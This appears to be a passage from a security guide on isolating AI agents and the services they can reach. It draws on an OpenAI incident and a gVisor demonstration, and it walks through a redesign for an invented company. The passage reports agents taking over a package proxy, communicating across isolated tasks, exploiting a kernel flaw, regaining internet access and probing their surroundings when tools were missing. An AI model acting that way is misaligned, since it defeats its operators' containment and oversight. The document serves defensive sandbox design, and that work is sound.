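Where possible, each run should have its own copy of a service. Separate copies would have kept OpenAI's agents from exchanging messages through the package proxy, and would have confined a takeover to one run. This is practical for a package proxy, since many copies can draw on one read-only store of packages, but harder for a company's Git server. Separate copies may not stop all communication. In the planned test that OpenAI described in October, its models found ways to communicate across tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

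The service should also offer as few functions as possible. GitLab points out that installing packages only requires downloading files, so operators can block the package proxy's administrative, configuration and token functions. OpenAI took a similar step in early July, but agents soon got back onto the internet through a different flaw. A list of permitted requests is safer than a list of forbidden ones, but a permitted request can still trigger a bug.

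For this reason, the service's own internet access matters more than its list of functions. An operator can fill the package store in advance from another machine, so the package proxy needs no internet access.

Patching is necessary but would not have been enough in July. An updated kernel would probably have stopped the exploit of 19 July, but no patch existed for the flaws in the package proxy because its developer did not know about them. Running the service in a separate sandbox helps in both cases, because an agent that has taken over the service then has more difficulty reaching the host.

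Each run also needs its own identity on the service so that the operator can trace misuse. On a package proxy, misuse should be fairly easy to notice. GitLab observes that normal traffic there is monotonous, mostly short connections and small, successful downloads. It suggests alerts, which someone must then act on, for long connections, large amounts of outbound data, repeated requests for missing packages, and any use of an administrative function.

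### gVisor's multi-agent demonstration

In their April 2026 demonstration, gVisor's developers sandboxed supporting services as well as agents. They ran a web browser, the agents, the model server and the chat server in separate gVisor containers. They also split a web-crawling system into separate containers for its database, message queue, temporary data store, browser and main interface. An attacker who took over the crawler's browser would still have to break into the database separately.

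One agent ran its commands in another gVisor container, which had its own copy of Docker. This kept the commands away from the agent's main program and stored settings. The setup also required options that gVisor leaves off by default.

| Option | Purpose in the demonstration | Added exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sockets and packet writing | Docker needs them to run inside gVisor | Programs can compose whole packets, including the headers that Netstack normally writes |
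| Host sockets | Connect the agent to the separate copy of Docker | Programs can use socket files in shared folders, including any that belong to software on the host |
| GPU support with every driver function allowed | Lets the model server use the GPUs | Programs with a GPU can reach graphics and video code in NVIDIA's driver |

None of these options exposes the host by itself. The shared Docker socket, for example, connected to a copy of Docker inside another sandbox, not the host's. But gVisor's setup instructions turn on all the options in the general configuration, which most containers use. Only the container with Docker needs raw sockets and packet writing, and the instructions later create a separate configuration for it. An operator adapting the design should leave those two options out of the general configuration.

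The demonstration also placed few limits on outbound network traffic. When one agent could not display a screenshot in its chat window, it uploaded the picture to a public image-hosting site and returned the link. The picture showed only gVisor's home page, so the upload did no harm. Uploading a confidential document the same way would have leaked it, even with every sandbox working as intended. Running the crawler in gVisor protected the host from the crawler but did not limit which sites it could contact when fetching web pages for an agent.

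gVisor's developers did not present this as a secure design. They turned off some authentication to keep the example simple and warned readers not to copy those settings. For real deployments, they suggest placing credentials and the program that enforces policy outside the agent's sandbox, and they describe gVisor as "necessary, but not sufficient". A microVM could take its place, so "necessary" is too strong, but the rest is sound.

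They also argue that trusted components, such as a memory database with no internet access, do not need a sandbox. The July incident is a reason for caution, because OpenAI's package proxy was also a trusted component. An agent can send hostile input to any service that accepts its requests. If that service shares a host with other valuable programs, a sandbox around it is probably worth adding.

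### OpenAI's changes after July

OpenAI's first steps were meant to stop the damage quickly. On 20 July, OpenAI did the following:

- It blocked the ExploitGym evaluation from running.
- It required a microVM for every workload in the affected research system and initially denied them all outbound access.
- It deleted the private links between those workloads and the web cache.
- It prevented anyone from creating new load balancers that faced the internet.
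- It cut off access to the package proxy, which it later removed from the system altogether.

OpenAI also paused its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed workloads one by one. Many were still on hold at publication on 18 August.

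OpenAI's technical report describes a longer-term plan to rebuild the research environment so that one failure does not lead to another. High-risk code has to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers limit its network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services this code can still contact. It is also adding controls to keep a workload, or a service that an agent has taken over, from changing its own network limits or creating a new route out. The report lists these as changes made, but describes several as still in progress.

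The August post gives a useful standard, which is that compromising one workload or supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI's old design failed that standard because control of the package proxy was enough.

The original plan let high-risk workloads use a cache of web content for specific purposes, and others could fetch live pages if OpenAI approved their case. By October the policy was stricter. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training.

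In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for every stage from research to public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) explains that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. These measures are precautions in case the isolation fails. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that isolated environments alone had failed to contain highly capable models.

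### The argument from usefulness

Strict limits can make agents less useful. Tuttle notes that an agent may need to copy a repository, install a package, query a database or upload its result, and that cutting off the network would make many such jobs impractical. OpenAI says its changes caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models. An ordinary company would not need measures on that scale, but its developers will still ask for exceptions.

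Each exception to the network restrictions restores some of the agent's access. Even a documentation site can contain planted instructions, and the agent's requests to the site can carry data out. Operators can still approve new destinations, but they should first consider what each one adds to the agent's access.

Network restrictions can interfere less with an agent's work if they are tightened after setup. Vercel's customers can change a sandbox's network rules while it runs, so they can allow package downloads during setup and then remove that access, or all network access, before the agent runs unfamiliar code. This works well if the operator knows in advance which packages the job requires. If a coding agent discovers halfway through that it needs another package, a person or an automated rule has to reopen access.

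Local copies of packages and documentation are another compromise. The agent can use them without internet access, although someone has to keep them up to date.

Giving agents what they need can also improve security. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The agent that started the message board, for example, was missing a file. Although such cases do not justify open internet access, they suggest that an operator who blocks a route should supply the missing material another way or give the agent a clear way to report that it cannot finish.

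### The running example's network after the redesign

The invented company starts by denying its agent all network access except a connection to one proxy. A firewall on the host and the cloud provider's network settings both enforce this rule, so the provider's settings would still restrict an agent that escaped to the host. Neither the agent's machine nor any of the services has access to the account that manages those settings.

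The proxy runs in its own sandbox on another machine. It decrypts the agent's requests, adds credentials where necessary and sends its logs to separate storage. The three original destinations now work as follows:

- **Package proxy:** each run gets a fresh copy in a separate gVisor sandbox. It can only serve downloads from the company's store of packages and has no internet access. A separate job fills the store, and a developer has to approve new packages.
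- **Git server:** the agent can fetch one repository and push to one branch. The company installs security updates promptly and blocks the server's own connections to the internet.
- **Model API:** the proxy adds the company's key and rejects any other. It allows queries to the model but not the API's file-storage functions.

The agent's reach is now much smaller. The table includes the new proxy, because it is a service that the agent can attack.

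| Service | What the agent can do if the service works as designed | What the agent gains if it takes the service over |
|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Download approved packages | Control of its own temporary copy |
| Git server | Read one repository and push to one branch | Every repository on the server |
| Model API | Query the model through the company's account | Whatever the provider's servers can contact |
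| New proxy | Send the requests listed above | One repository's token, the model API key, and unfiltered access to the other services |

The agent can now use one repository instead of 40, and the package proxy no longer leads to the internet.

The Git server is the largest remaining risk inside the company, because a serious flaw in it would still expose every repository. The company could reduce that risk by copying the one repository to a temporary Git server for each run. A separate job would then transfer the finished branch to the main server. This takes more work to set up, so the company might reserve it for agents that handle code or documents from strangers.

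The redesign can't prevent the agent from sending the repository's code to the model provider, because the model needs to read the code to repair it. The agent can still push a harmful change to its branch, and the company depends on its reviewer to catch it.
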